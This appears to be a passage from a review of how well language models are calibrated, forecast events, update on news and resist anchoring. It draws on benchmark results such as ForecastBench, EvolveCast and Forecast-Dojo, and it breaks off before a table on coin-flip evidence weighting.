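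*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* summarises a 2026 explanation by Xie and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning tends to produce calibrated confidence and methods that optimise a reward tend to produce overconfidence. The theory of scoring rules suggests this is because supervised fine-tuning minimises a logarithmic score on each token, and that score is proper. A reward for correct or popular answers usually has no penalty for unwarranted confidence, unless developers build a proper score into it.

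More recent results vary too much for the old finding to be a general rule. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 post-trained models on 200 four-option questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. They kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them, and ran each model three times. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

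Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, whereas language models are usually criticized for overconfidence. Letting OpenAI's GPT-5 reason for longer improved its score from 0.141 at the lowest setting to about 0.12 at the two higher ones.

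The Brier score depends on both how often answers are right and how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The second effect can be measured by comparing the actual score with the score for stating the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by about 0.04. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which gives 0.208 by the same calculation, so varying confidence improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10. The volunteer knew less but was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was only one person answering 200 questions, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

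*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found severe overconfidence in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

The gap was much larger when Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's stated chance of resolving a problem averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. The ECE was 0.513, almost equal to the difference between the average stated chance and the success rate, which is only possible if nearly all the errors go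 in the same direction. The model was therefore overconfident at almost every level of stated confidence.

Good calibration on one kind of question is thus weak evidence of good calibration on another. It also does not guarantee that the probabilities are useful. *Truth in Contrast* improved the calibration of confidence drawn from token likelihoods, but every method it compared was poor at separating true claims from false ones in languages with little training text.

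### Forecasts from the question alone

Forecasts are a harder test because nobody knows the answers yet. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested leading models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The models were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency of the outcome as the probability.

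Later models have done somewhat better. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without news or search results. On events after the models' training data, four Claude models, all now several releases old, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving the overall frequency as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.216. The newer Claude models were no better than the older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

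Li and colleagues also split the Brier score for Claude Opus into its parts, for events before and after the end of its training data:

| | Events before | Events after |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

On the newer events the model looks better calibrated and has a better Brier score, but its estimated resolution is lower. The Brier score improved because calibration errors were smaller and the events were easier. The margins of error overlap, so the differences may be partly chance, but one would expect this pattern from a model that knows less and hedges more. The four Claude models' errors were also more correlated on newer events, at 0.75 on average compared with 0.53 on older ones.

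The models here had no new evidence, so their low resolution does not count as a failure to update. When a well-calibrated model does have evidence, using it poorly can still limit the accuracy of its forecasts. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave every model the same search results and market prices for 1,367 real events. Many models had small calibration errors, but they also recalled events inaccurately and misunderstood their sources.

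### ForecastBench and the comparison with experts

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, who had exceptional records in the earlier tournament. Its questions concern events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that a model therefore cannot have memorised the answers. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute generates the rest from datasets such as share prices and economic statistics. Systems on the main leaderboard may search the web, use other tools and combine several models.

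Since March 2026 the institute has reported results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The institute adjusts the Brier score for question difficulty, because different forecasters answered different questions. On the resulting scale, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50.

In October 2025, the superforecasters were clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute extended the trend and predicted that models would catch up in late 2026. In April 2026, the superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* by the forecasting company Good Judgment. In early July, the superforecasters were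 still first overall, with 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from them, with p-values of about 0.15. These results do not rule out a difference, especially for the systems with lower p-values. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and by 11 August it led on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6.

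The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 without any change in their forecasts, a single set that 39 of them made in July 2024. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), traces the drop to how the institute rescales its scores, which lowers everyone's index when the question pool gets harder.

The old human forecasts are also the main reason to doubt the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute compares constantly improving systems with people who forecast two years earlier, mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites evidence that teams do better than individuals. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with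 time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also questions how much forecasting the systems do. On market questions, ForecastBench supplies an earlier market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus compared 527 entries, including the superforecasters, with the market price on the day forecasts were due. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 entries did significantly worse than that price and none did significantly better. The price was ten days newer than the one supplied, so it is a demanding standard. But copying the older price would have earned a Brier Index of about 70.9, and three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard scored no higher.

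The institute's own baseline tests, in which it runs models with and without the price, give a cleaner comparison. Dominus found that the models' median index was 51.5 without the price, little better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still by submitting the price unchanged, so on average their departures from this evidence made their forecasts worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, however, scored about 5.7 and 4.7 points higher than copying the price would have.

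Tests with newer human forecasts also show a small gap. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the best ten systems scored −20.03 relative to the professionals, where zero would mean equal performance. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the score was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer difference was far from statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

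*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in late August in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and AI. De Neufville has worked with a company that enters an AI system. Most of the leading systems are specialised and combine models with search and other tools. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated in November that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these specialised systems.

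The best AI systems are therefore close to expert forecasters in overall accuracy, but these rankings don't separate calibration from resolution. Murphy's results suggest that poor calibration accounts for little of the remaining error in strong systems. When Murphy adjusted the forecasts of a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro to correct any consistent overconfidence or underconfidence, overall accuracy did not clearly improve, but giving the system the market price substantially improved its accuracy on market questions.

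### Why past events make an unsafe test

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test models on questions that have already been settled, usually called backtesting. The model is supposed to forecast from an earlier date, but the test is vulnerable to leakage, where information from after that date affects the forecast. Leakage makes a model appear to separate likely events from unlikely ones by reasoning well, when it has only remembered or looked up what happened.

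One source of leakage is the model's parametric knowledge. If the event took place before the knowledge cutoff, the model may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. Several 2026 papers found that telling the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date only partly solves this problem.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, asked models to predict events as if it were 1, 14 or 30 days before they happened. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the researchers counted a leak.

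| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 42.0 |

These figures probably overstate the problem, because Ding and colleagues counted a leak whenever the model's answer matched the later outcome. A forecaster who didn't know the outcome would also get some answers right, especially the day before an event. The steep fall for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 may be partly due to such correct guesses, though Ding and colleagues attribute it to the models' weak grasp of exact dates. Gemini's rate of about 40% even at 30 days is harder to explain as good forecasting. A second task, in which the models wrote encyclopedia-style summaries as of an earlier date, avoids most of this ambiguity. Between 13% and 17% of the claims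 in those summaries came from after that date.

Models also leaked less when the prompt explicitly told them to use only information from before a date than when it asked them to assume it was that date. Putting the instruction before the question reduced leakage too. A model that reliably distinguished the information it was allowed to use from the rest should not depend so much on the prompt's phrasing.

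Suppressing a fact is harder when the question does not mention it. A model told to answer as if it were 2019 may avoid naming the Covid-19 pandemic but still predict that a conference planned for spring 2020 will be cancelled. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this indirect influence on three older models in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* A basic instruction to ignore later knowledge worked on 65% to 81% of questions about events. The models chose the right answer for the earlier date on only 39% to 62% of questions about the consequences of events.

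The models often did worse when told to reason step by step. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate on questions about consequences fell from about 50% to 25%. Asai and colleagues suggest that the reasoning brings back facts from after the cutoff. The models did better when they first restated the date limit and then briefly recalled relevant facts from before it. This raised GPT-4o's rate to 66%, but a third of its answers were still wrong. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), which Li and colleagues cite, likewise concluded that a model told to forget something does not behave like a model that never learned it.

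None of the Claude models in Li and colleagues' test scored better on events before the end of its training data than on events after it. Many market questions concern details that a model may never have learned or cannot recall from the question alone. But questions with heavy betting, a rough sign of prominence, were relatively easy for the models when the events fell within the training period and relatively hard when they came later. Recall therefore seems to help most with famous events, and an average over all questions can hide this benefit.

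Using only events after the knowledge cutoff removes most of this risk, although published cutoffs are not always accurate. It does not prevent leakage through search, because a search engine may return an article written after the event or an old page that somebody has since updated. Murphy used four safeguards. The system filtered search results by date, had a language model screen the results for later information, cut off its data tools at the forecast date and blocked websites that would reveal the answer. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results.

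A small share of leaked search results can affect a larger share of questions. If a system reads 20 results per question and each has an independent 1.5% chance of containing a leak, about 26% of questions will include at least one. Many leaks won't reveal the outcome, so the effect on accuracy may be much smaller, but it is hard to measure. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, raises this concern about the AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 in a backtest where 1.65% of search results had leakage. Leaks that affected only a few questions could produce a lead of 0.003.

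## Do language models revise their forecasts when news arrives?

Language models generally forecast better when they can read newer news. It is harder to tell whether they revise their forecasts by the right amount, because nobody knows exactly how much a real news story should change a probability. The study that addresses this most directly compared models with a crowd of human forecasters and concluded that the models revised their forecasts too little, but its measurements only weakly support that conclusion.

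### How EvolveCast works

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduced EvolveCast, a test built from yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were posted after October 2023 and each had at least 100 individual forecasts. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a community prediction, which changes as people revise them.

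The researchers used the comments under each question to identify when news had probably arrived. They ignored comments by bots and comments shorter than 20 characters. For each remaining new comment, they searched Google for articles from the preceding week and kept the one closest in meaning. This produced 1,613 pairs of a question and a news article. Some questions appear in several pairs, each with different news.

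The model makes two forecasts for each pair of a question and a news article. The first prompt contains the question and gives the day it was posted as today's date. The second adds the article's headline and uses the article's publication date instead. Both tell the model that it has no access to later updates. The second prompt does not include the model's earlier forecast, so the "revision" is the difference between two separate answers.

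Yuan and colleagues obtained probabilities in two ways. In the first, the model gave a score from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the second, the model answered yes or no, and they averaged the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer.

Call the model's two forecasts p₀ and p₁ and the crowd's forecasts on the same dates h₀ and h₁. The model's shift is Δp = p₁ − p₀ and the crowd's is Δh = h₁ − h₀. The main measures are:

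directional agreement = share of pairs in which both forecasts rose, both fell or both stayed still

size error = average of (Δp − Δh)²

change in Brier score = average of [(p₁ − h₁)² − (p₀ − h₀)²]

Any change in a 1–10 score counts as a rise or fall, while changes in token probability smaller than 0.05 count as no change. The Brier score here measures distance from the crowd's forecast instead of from the outcome, so a negative change means the model moved closer to the crowd.

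Suppose the crowd goes from 60% to 80% and a model goes from 50% to 60%. The directions agree, the size error is (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01, and the change in Brier score is 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03.

### What EvolveCast found

Yuan and colleagues tested three small reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and an ordinary model matched to each. The table shows the results for the 1–10 scores.

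| Model | Directional agreement | Size error | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.0258 | +0.0232 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.0262 | +0.0238 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.35 | 0.0232 | +0.0210 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.26 | 0.0256 | +0.0231 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.34 | 0.0237 | +0.0214 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.0267 | +0.0244 |

The reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts, and the difference was clear at the two larger sizes. Using token probabilities gave nearly the same results, with agreement between 0.21 and 0.34.

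The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, instead of asking for probabilities. Agreement rose to 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 0.49 for the 8-billion one.

Giving the reasoning models every headline since the question was posted, instead of only the latest, did not help consistently. With 1–10 scores, agreement stayed at about 0.25 for the smallest model and fell from 0.35 to 0.32 and from 0.34 to 0.30 for the other two. When asked for a direction, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where the crowd had not moved, compared with 221 when it saw one headline.

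Showing the models the crowd's forecast for the date in the prompt did not help consistently either. Agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.28 for the smallest model and fell to 0.31 for the other two, although a model could have followed most large shifts by copying that forecast.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models "often track the correct update direction" but that the size of their revisions is "heavily underresponsive".

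### Do the measurements support the conclusions?

The figures for directional agreement fit poorly with the statement that models often get the direction right. Choosing at random among "up", "down" and "still" would match the crowd a third of the time. Four of the six models did worse than that, and the other two barely did better. Answers to the direct question support the claim more, but even then the models disagreed with the crowd on more than half the pairs. The two larger models also strongly favoured "still". The paper does not report how often always answering "still" would match the crowd, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from understanding the news.

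Low agreement doesn't show that the models misunderstood the news, though, because the smallest change they can report on the ten-point scale is about ten percentage points. If the crowd moves from 62% to 65%, EvolveCast counts a rise, but a model that agreed exactly with both forecasts would have to answer 6 out of 10 each time, which counts as no change.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, which adds to the problem. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a forecasting system built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same 500 questions. The two runs' forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% moved from one side of 50% to the other. Each forecast was the median of five attempts, so the single answers in EvolveCast probably vary more.

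Models are much better at revising in the right direction when the evidence is unambiguous. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) paired short descriptions of everyday scenes with a claim and an extra sentence that people had labelled as making the claim more or less likely. All 15 model set-ups moved in the labelled direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. They included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but also two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so small size alone doesn't explain the low scores in EvolveCast. Those scores may be low partly because some headlines are ambiguous or weren't what moved the crowd.

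The evidence on size is weaker still. If the crowd's forecast rises by 20 points, a model whose forecast rises by 10 and one whose forecast rises by 30 both get a size error of 0.01, so the measure cannot distinguish underreaction from overreaction. Jhang also points out that the main text of the EvolveCast paper never directly compares how far models and people moved their forecasts. An average of Δp ÷ Δh, or the average size of the shifts for models and for people, would have been more informative.

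The change in Brier score looks like separate evidence, but it largely repeats the size error. Since p₁ − h₁ equals (p₀ − h₀) + (Δp − Δh), squaring gives:

change in Brier score = size error + 2 × average of (p₀ − h₀)(Δp − Δh)

The last term is negative when models' revisions correct their initial disagreement with the crowd, and zero when the revisions are unrelated to that disagreement. In the table, the change in Brier score is about 90% of the size error for every model, so this correction was small.

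The change can also be positive when the news improves a forecast. In the earlier example, the model moved from 50% to 60%, closer to the crowd's new forecast of 80%, but the change was positive because the crowd had moved further. Comparing both of the model's forecasts with the crowd's new one would have given 0.2² − 0.3² = −0.05, an improvement.

A further difficulty lies in how the paper converts the crowd's forecasts. If P is the crowd's probability, the printed formula is:

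h = σ((ln P − ln 0.5) ÷ ln 2), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

| Crowd's probability | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted value | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The formula turns complete certainty into 0.73. A crowd forecast that rises from 50% to 90% appears to move by 0.20, while one that falls from 50% to 10% appears to move by 0.41. The paper doesn't describe converting the models' scores in this way. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, a model that exactly matched the rise from 50% to 90% would get a size error of 0.04, well above the averages in the table. The formula would therefore penalise models for responding fully to news that makes an event more likely.

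The conversion preserves the order of probabilities, so it does not affect direction. But the paper defines P as the probability of "the correct outcome". If this means the outcome that occurred, then for every question that resolved "no", P is the probability of "no" and rises as the event becomes less likely. The models' scores always refer to "yes", so the comparison would have the wrong sign on those questions. The definition may just be loosely worded, and checking the researchers' code could settle this.

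Results from models this small might not apply to larger ones, even if the measurements were perfect. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asked models to continue series of numbers and found that large models' short-term forecasts were close to rational, while smaller models showed human-like biases.

### Crowd or outcome?

Yuan and colleagues compared models with the crowd because an outcome can make a sensible revision look bad. Suppose good evidence justifies raising a forecast from 5% to 10%, and the event then happens. A forecast of 100% would have scored best, but nobody had grounds for it at the time. The crowd's forecast reflects what people knew on the day, and Metaculus's community predictions have a good record of calibration.

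This objection is strong for a single question but weaker for an average over many, because the Brier score is proper. The real drawback of outcomes is noise. Suppose news should move a forecast from 30% to 50%, and a model moves only to 40%. Its Brier score improves by 0.13 if the event happens and worsens by 0.07 if it doesn't, an average improvement of 0.03. About 45 independent questions would distinguish this from chance. Moving all the way to 50% would improve the score by another 0.01 on average, and detecting that would take about 400 questions. Researchers can therefore use outcomes to show fairly easily that news helps a model, but they need far more data to show that the model should have moved further.

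The crowd's shift is less noisy, but it may not be the shift the model should make. In EvolveCast, it covers the period from when the question was posted to when the article was published, while the model usually sees one headline from that period. People may have changed their forecasts because of other news or because a deadline was approaching.

The right shift in percentage points also depends on the starting point. Evidence that moves the crowd from 50% to 80% should move a model that starts at 90% only to about 97%, but by EvolveCast's measure that shift would be 23 points too small. Comparing shifts in log-odds would avoid this problem.

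Traders in a prediction market can also know something before it is published. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) examined bets on the next day's temperature. When the official forecast changed by a typical 0.43°F, the market's forecast moved by only 0.016°F, apparently because the traders already had the information. A language model that knew only an old forecast could learn a lot from the same update, so it may need to revise its forecast much more than the market did.

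Finally, the crowd may revise its forecasts by the wrong amount. The tournament forecasters described earlier revised theirs too much by one test and slightly too little by another. Researchers can check a crowd's revisions more easily where the correct probability is easier to calculate, as in live sports betting. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) sets out a test that compares each change in betting price with the change in the chance of winning implied by the state of the game.

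Outcomes can be used to test the size of revisions more directly than an average score does. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a method from economics that estimates:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

If revisions are the right size, they don't predict the remaining error and b is zero. It is positive if forecasters should have moved further and negative if they moved too far. The researchers had a language model forecast series of numbers and found a negative b in all six versions of the task. The model overreacted to recent data, which is the opposite of EvolveCast's conclusion, though a number series is very different from a headline. Applying the same method to EvolveCast's questions as they resolve would show directly whether the models had moved too little.

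*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the martingale property to check whether a model's starting probability predicts the direction of its revision. This check requires neither crowd forecasts nor known outcomes. Like the movement test, it cannot show that a model took the relevant news into account.

### Stronger models and dated news

Studies from 2026 have tested stronger models, mostly by scoring their forecasts against actual outcomes. They find that news usually improves the forecasts, though prediction markets are still usually more accurate. They do not establish that the models revise their forecasts too little.

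*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, made forecasts on several dates during each event and could search an archive of news articles published by then. The researchers scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score that sums the errors across all possible answers and runs from 0 to 2.

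| Forecaster | First third of the event | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Models without tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
| Models with news search and other tools | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Market price | 0.597 | 0.438 |

The models without tools did not improve, so the gain came from the research and not just from being closer to the deadline. Scores also improved more from one forecast to the next when more new evidence had appeared, by 0.071 with the most new evidence and 0.007 with the least.

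The market improved about two and a half times as much as the models, but this doesn't prove that the models underreacted. Traders may have had information that was missing from the archive, and a model may have failed to find an article that it would have used correctly. Models that recorded more of the new evidence tended to improve more (rank correlation 0.74), while the number of searches was much more weakly related to improvement (0.31). A filter on the questions also slightly favoured the market by removing some events where the price had barely moved or had moved away from the eventual answer. It removed at most 45 of 423 candidate events for this reason, so it probably explains little of the gap.

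In the main version of this test, the models started fresh on each date, so they had no earlier forecast to revise. In another version, they carried forward a notebook of their beliefs and evidence, which helped six models and hurt the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 (lower is better), mostly because it produced fewer unusable answers. The notebook had a clearer effect on cost, which fell by a median of 24% for the five commercial models.

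*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) found that updating over time hurt forecasts more. It gave agents, which are models that can search and act over many steps, the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026, one day at a time. The agents forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Nepal, and could revise their forecasts at any time. The table shows how often GPT-5.5's leading answer was correct.

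| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| No new articles after the start | 17.9% |
| New articles every day, with forecasts revised over time | 24.8% |
| Each question asked afresh, the day before it resolved | 31.2% |

GPT-5.5's forecasts improved about half as much with the daily news as they did when the model was asked afresh with the same archive. Some of the shortfall may come from holding on to old forecasts, but asking afresh also had the model work on one question at a time, which could explain part of the difference.

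Goel and colleagues then gave five agents the same poor starting forecasts, taken from the weakest agent. These forecasts scored below zero on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for making no forecasts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, but no agent reached zero by the end. The agents were therefore slow to abandon bad forecasts, even though the negative scores they received as questions resolved were evidence that the forecasts were poor. In *Forecast-Dojo*, by contrast, the notebooks contained the models' own work, which was usually better.

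Agents sometimes failed at an earlier step because they did not look at the news. In initial runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents made forecasts on the first day and then skipped the remaining days until the researchers added prompts encouraging them to update. GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions of the models tested and performed poorly, even though it was rarely overconfident.

When GPT-5.5 did revise, its forecasts often moved with Polymarket's. On the Nepal question, it followed the market with a short delay, which Goel and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of social media posts in its archive. It moved ahead of the market on the Super Bowl winner but did much worse on the Grammy awards. These are only a few examples, but in them a frontier model made large and reasonable revisions.

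In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) compared ten models' forecasts with market prices at five points in the life of 150 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Just after the markets opened, four models had better Brier scores than the market price. Just before they closed, every model's score was at least 1.7 times the market's (lower is better). The ratio exaggerates the decline, because the market's error is small by then and even a modest gap produces a large ratio. Search helped every model most at this last point, so the models were using late news. The study gives no margins of error.

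More news did not always improve forecasts, and search made them worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date that Lee and colleagues tested. Without search, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on political questions, but with search its Brier score, where lower is better, was 48% higher than the market's. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also found that recent news sometimes reduced accuracy, and attributed this partly to models giving too much weight to rumours and the latest events.

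Small models may treat the amount of news as evidence that an event will happen. Lu and Zhang found that the average forecast rose from 20% when the system used no articles to 46% when it used three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. The questions with more coverage may have been different in other ways. But forecasting from each article separately and taking the median reduced the error, which suggests that the number of articles was part of the cause. The same tendency could explain why EvolveCast's 7-billion-parameter model gave more false "up" answers when it was given more headlines.

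Greater confidence is not a reliable sign of a good revision either. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked two agents' probabilities while they researched questions. Both agents became more confident on all three sets of questions. Their final forecasts were usually more accurate than their first ones, but accuracy did not improve at every step. *AlphaBet* (2026), another forecasting system, warns its agents that "numerical movement is not evidence of a good update" and allows them to leave a forecast unchanged if they can justify doing so.

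## Do language models anchor on a number or cling to a first answer?

Controlled experiments show that the same language model can make the mistake of keeping an answer because it gave that answer earlier, and then the mistake of dropping it because somebody objects. Anchoring and giving way to objections are both much rarer when the model knows the answer or can work it out.

### Anchoring on irrelevant numbers

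To repeat the wheel-of-fortune experiment with a model, researchers need a number that is plainly worthless. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, isolates the effect by giving the same number two different sources. The model estimates a quantity after seeing a number that is 1.5 times the true value, or the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts say that an unrelated random-number generator produced the number, and others attribute it to a reliable reference source. The measure is:

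anchoring index = ln(estimate after high number ÷ estimate after low number) ÷ ln(high number ÷ low number)

Suppose a bridge is 600 metres long, so the two numbers are 900 and 400. A model that estimates 660 metres after the high number and 540 after the low one has an index of ln 1.22 ÷ ln 2.25, or about 0.25. An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. Any index above 0 is an error when the number comes from the random-number generator, but a positive index is reasonable when it comes from the reliable source, unless the model already knows the answer.

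Anchoring can disappear completely when a model knows the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its anchoring index was exactly zero on general-knowledge quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented ones, compared with about 0.49 for people in earlier research. Averaging the model's two results would give roughly the human figure but misrepresent both. Bose adds that the high index may not be a bias, because the number was the only information the model had about the invented quantities.

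The same doubt applies to tests where the number looks like help from the user. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), six models counted the errors in a passage, and some prompts stated a count that was too low. The stated count significantly changed every model's answer. The effect was largest for GPT-5.4, whose average shift was about 2.5 times the standard deviation of its shifts across passages. Two Claude models also followed the stated count closely. Two Gemini models moved much less, but they undercounted errors even without the low number, so their results are weak evidence of resistance.

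Models that grade other people's work show a similar pattern. Seven of the eight models in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave lower scores when the prompt included details of an earlier assessment. The standardized effects ranged from 0.09 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts also presented the work as a revision, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score.

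Design choices like these leave a lot of room for different conclusions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) varied the model, the persona in the prompt, the anchor's distance and presentation, the question, and the treatment of outliers to create 2,430 versions of one anchoring test.

Training a model to reason may reduce anchoring, even though prompting older models to reason did not. Two of the studies that Jhang reviews found less anchoring in reasoning models, one in numerical estimates and the other in price negotiations. A third found that anchoring persisted even when researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the number. According to *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), that study covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which all came out before OpenAI's first reasoning models.

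Resisting an anchor isn't always a good sign. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models resisted anchors when confidently wrong, while less confident models gave in even when accurate. Certainty about a stale fact could therefore make a model both pass an anchoring test and fail to update.

### What 64 coin flips are worth

Coin flips allow an exact test of updating. *Martingale Score* cites a 2025 experiment in which language models started with a biased view of a coin but followed Bayes' rule once they had seen enough flips. But a correct prediction doesn't show how easily further evidence would change it.

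Suppose one coin has landed heads in 3 of 4 flips and another in 75 of 100. Both records suggest 75%, but four tails in a row should change the first estimate far more. For an observer who starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely, the probability of heads after k heads in n flips is:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record. The estimate for the first coin therefore starts at 67% and falls to 40% after the four tails, while the estimate for the second starts at 75% and falls only to 72%.

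Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief and the amount of evidence behind it the weight. To measure weight, they show the model m new flips and see how the old and new evidence compete. If π is the share of heads in the old record and κ the share in the new flips, the ideal prediction is:

(nπ + mκ + 1) ÷ (n + m + 2)

A change in the old share moves this prediction with a slope of a = n ÷ (n + m + 2), and a change in the new share with a slope of S = m ÷ (n + m + 2). The denominators cancel when one slope is divided by the other, so:

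weight = m × a ÷ S = n

The researchers estimate the two slopes from a model's answers to many records. If a model is given 64 old flips and 16 new ones, and the slopes are 0.5 and 0.4, the weight is 16 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 20. The model treats the 64 old flips as if they were 20, so it gives the new flips too much influence.

Li and colleagues presented the old flips either in full, as a sequence of heads and tails, or as a summary of the counts, which an ideal observer would treat identically. They also asked for the estimate in two ways, as the number of heads to expect in the next 100 flips and as the probability of heads on the next one. The table shows the weight, measured in flips, that five of the nine open-weight models gave to 64 flips when they answered without writing out any reasoning, where the correct value is always 64.

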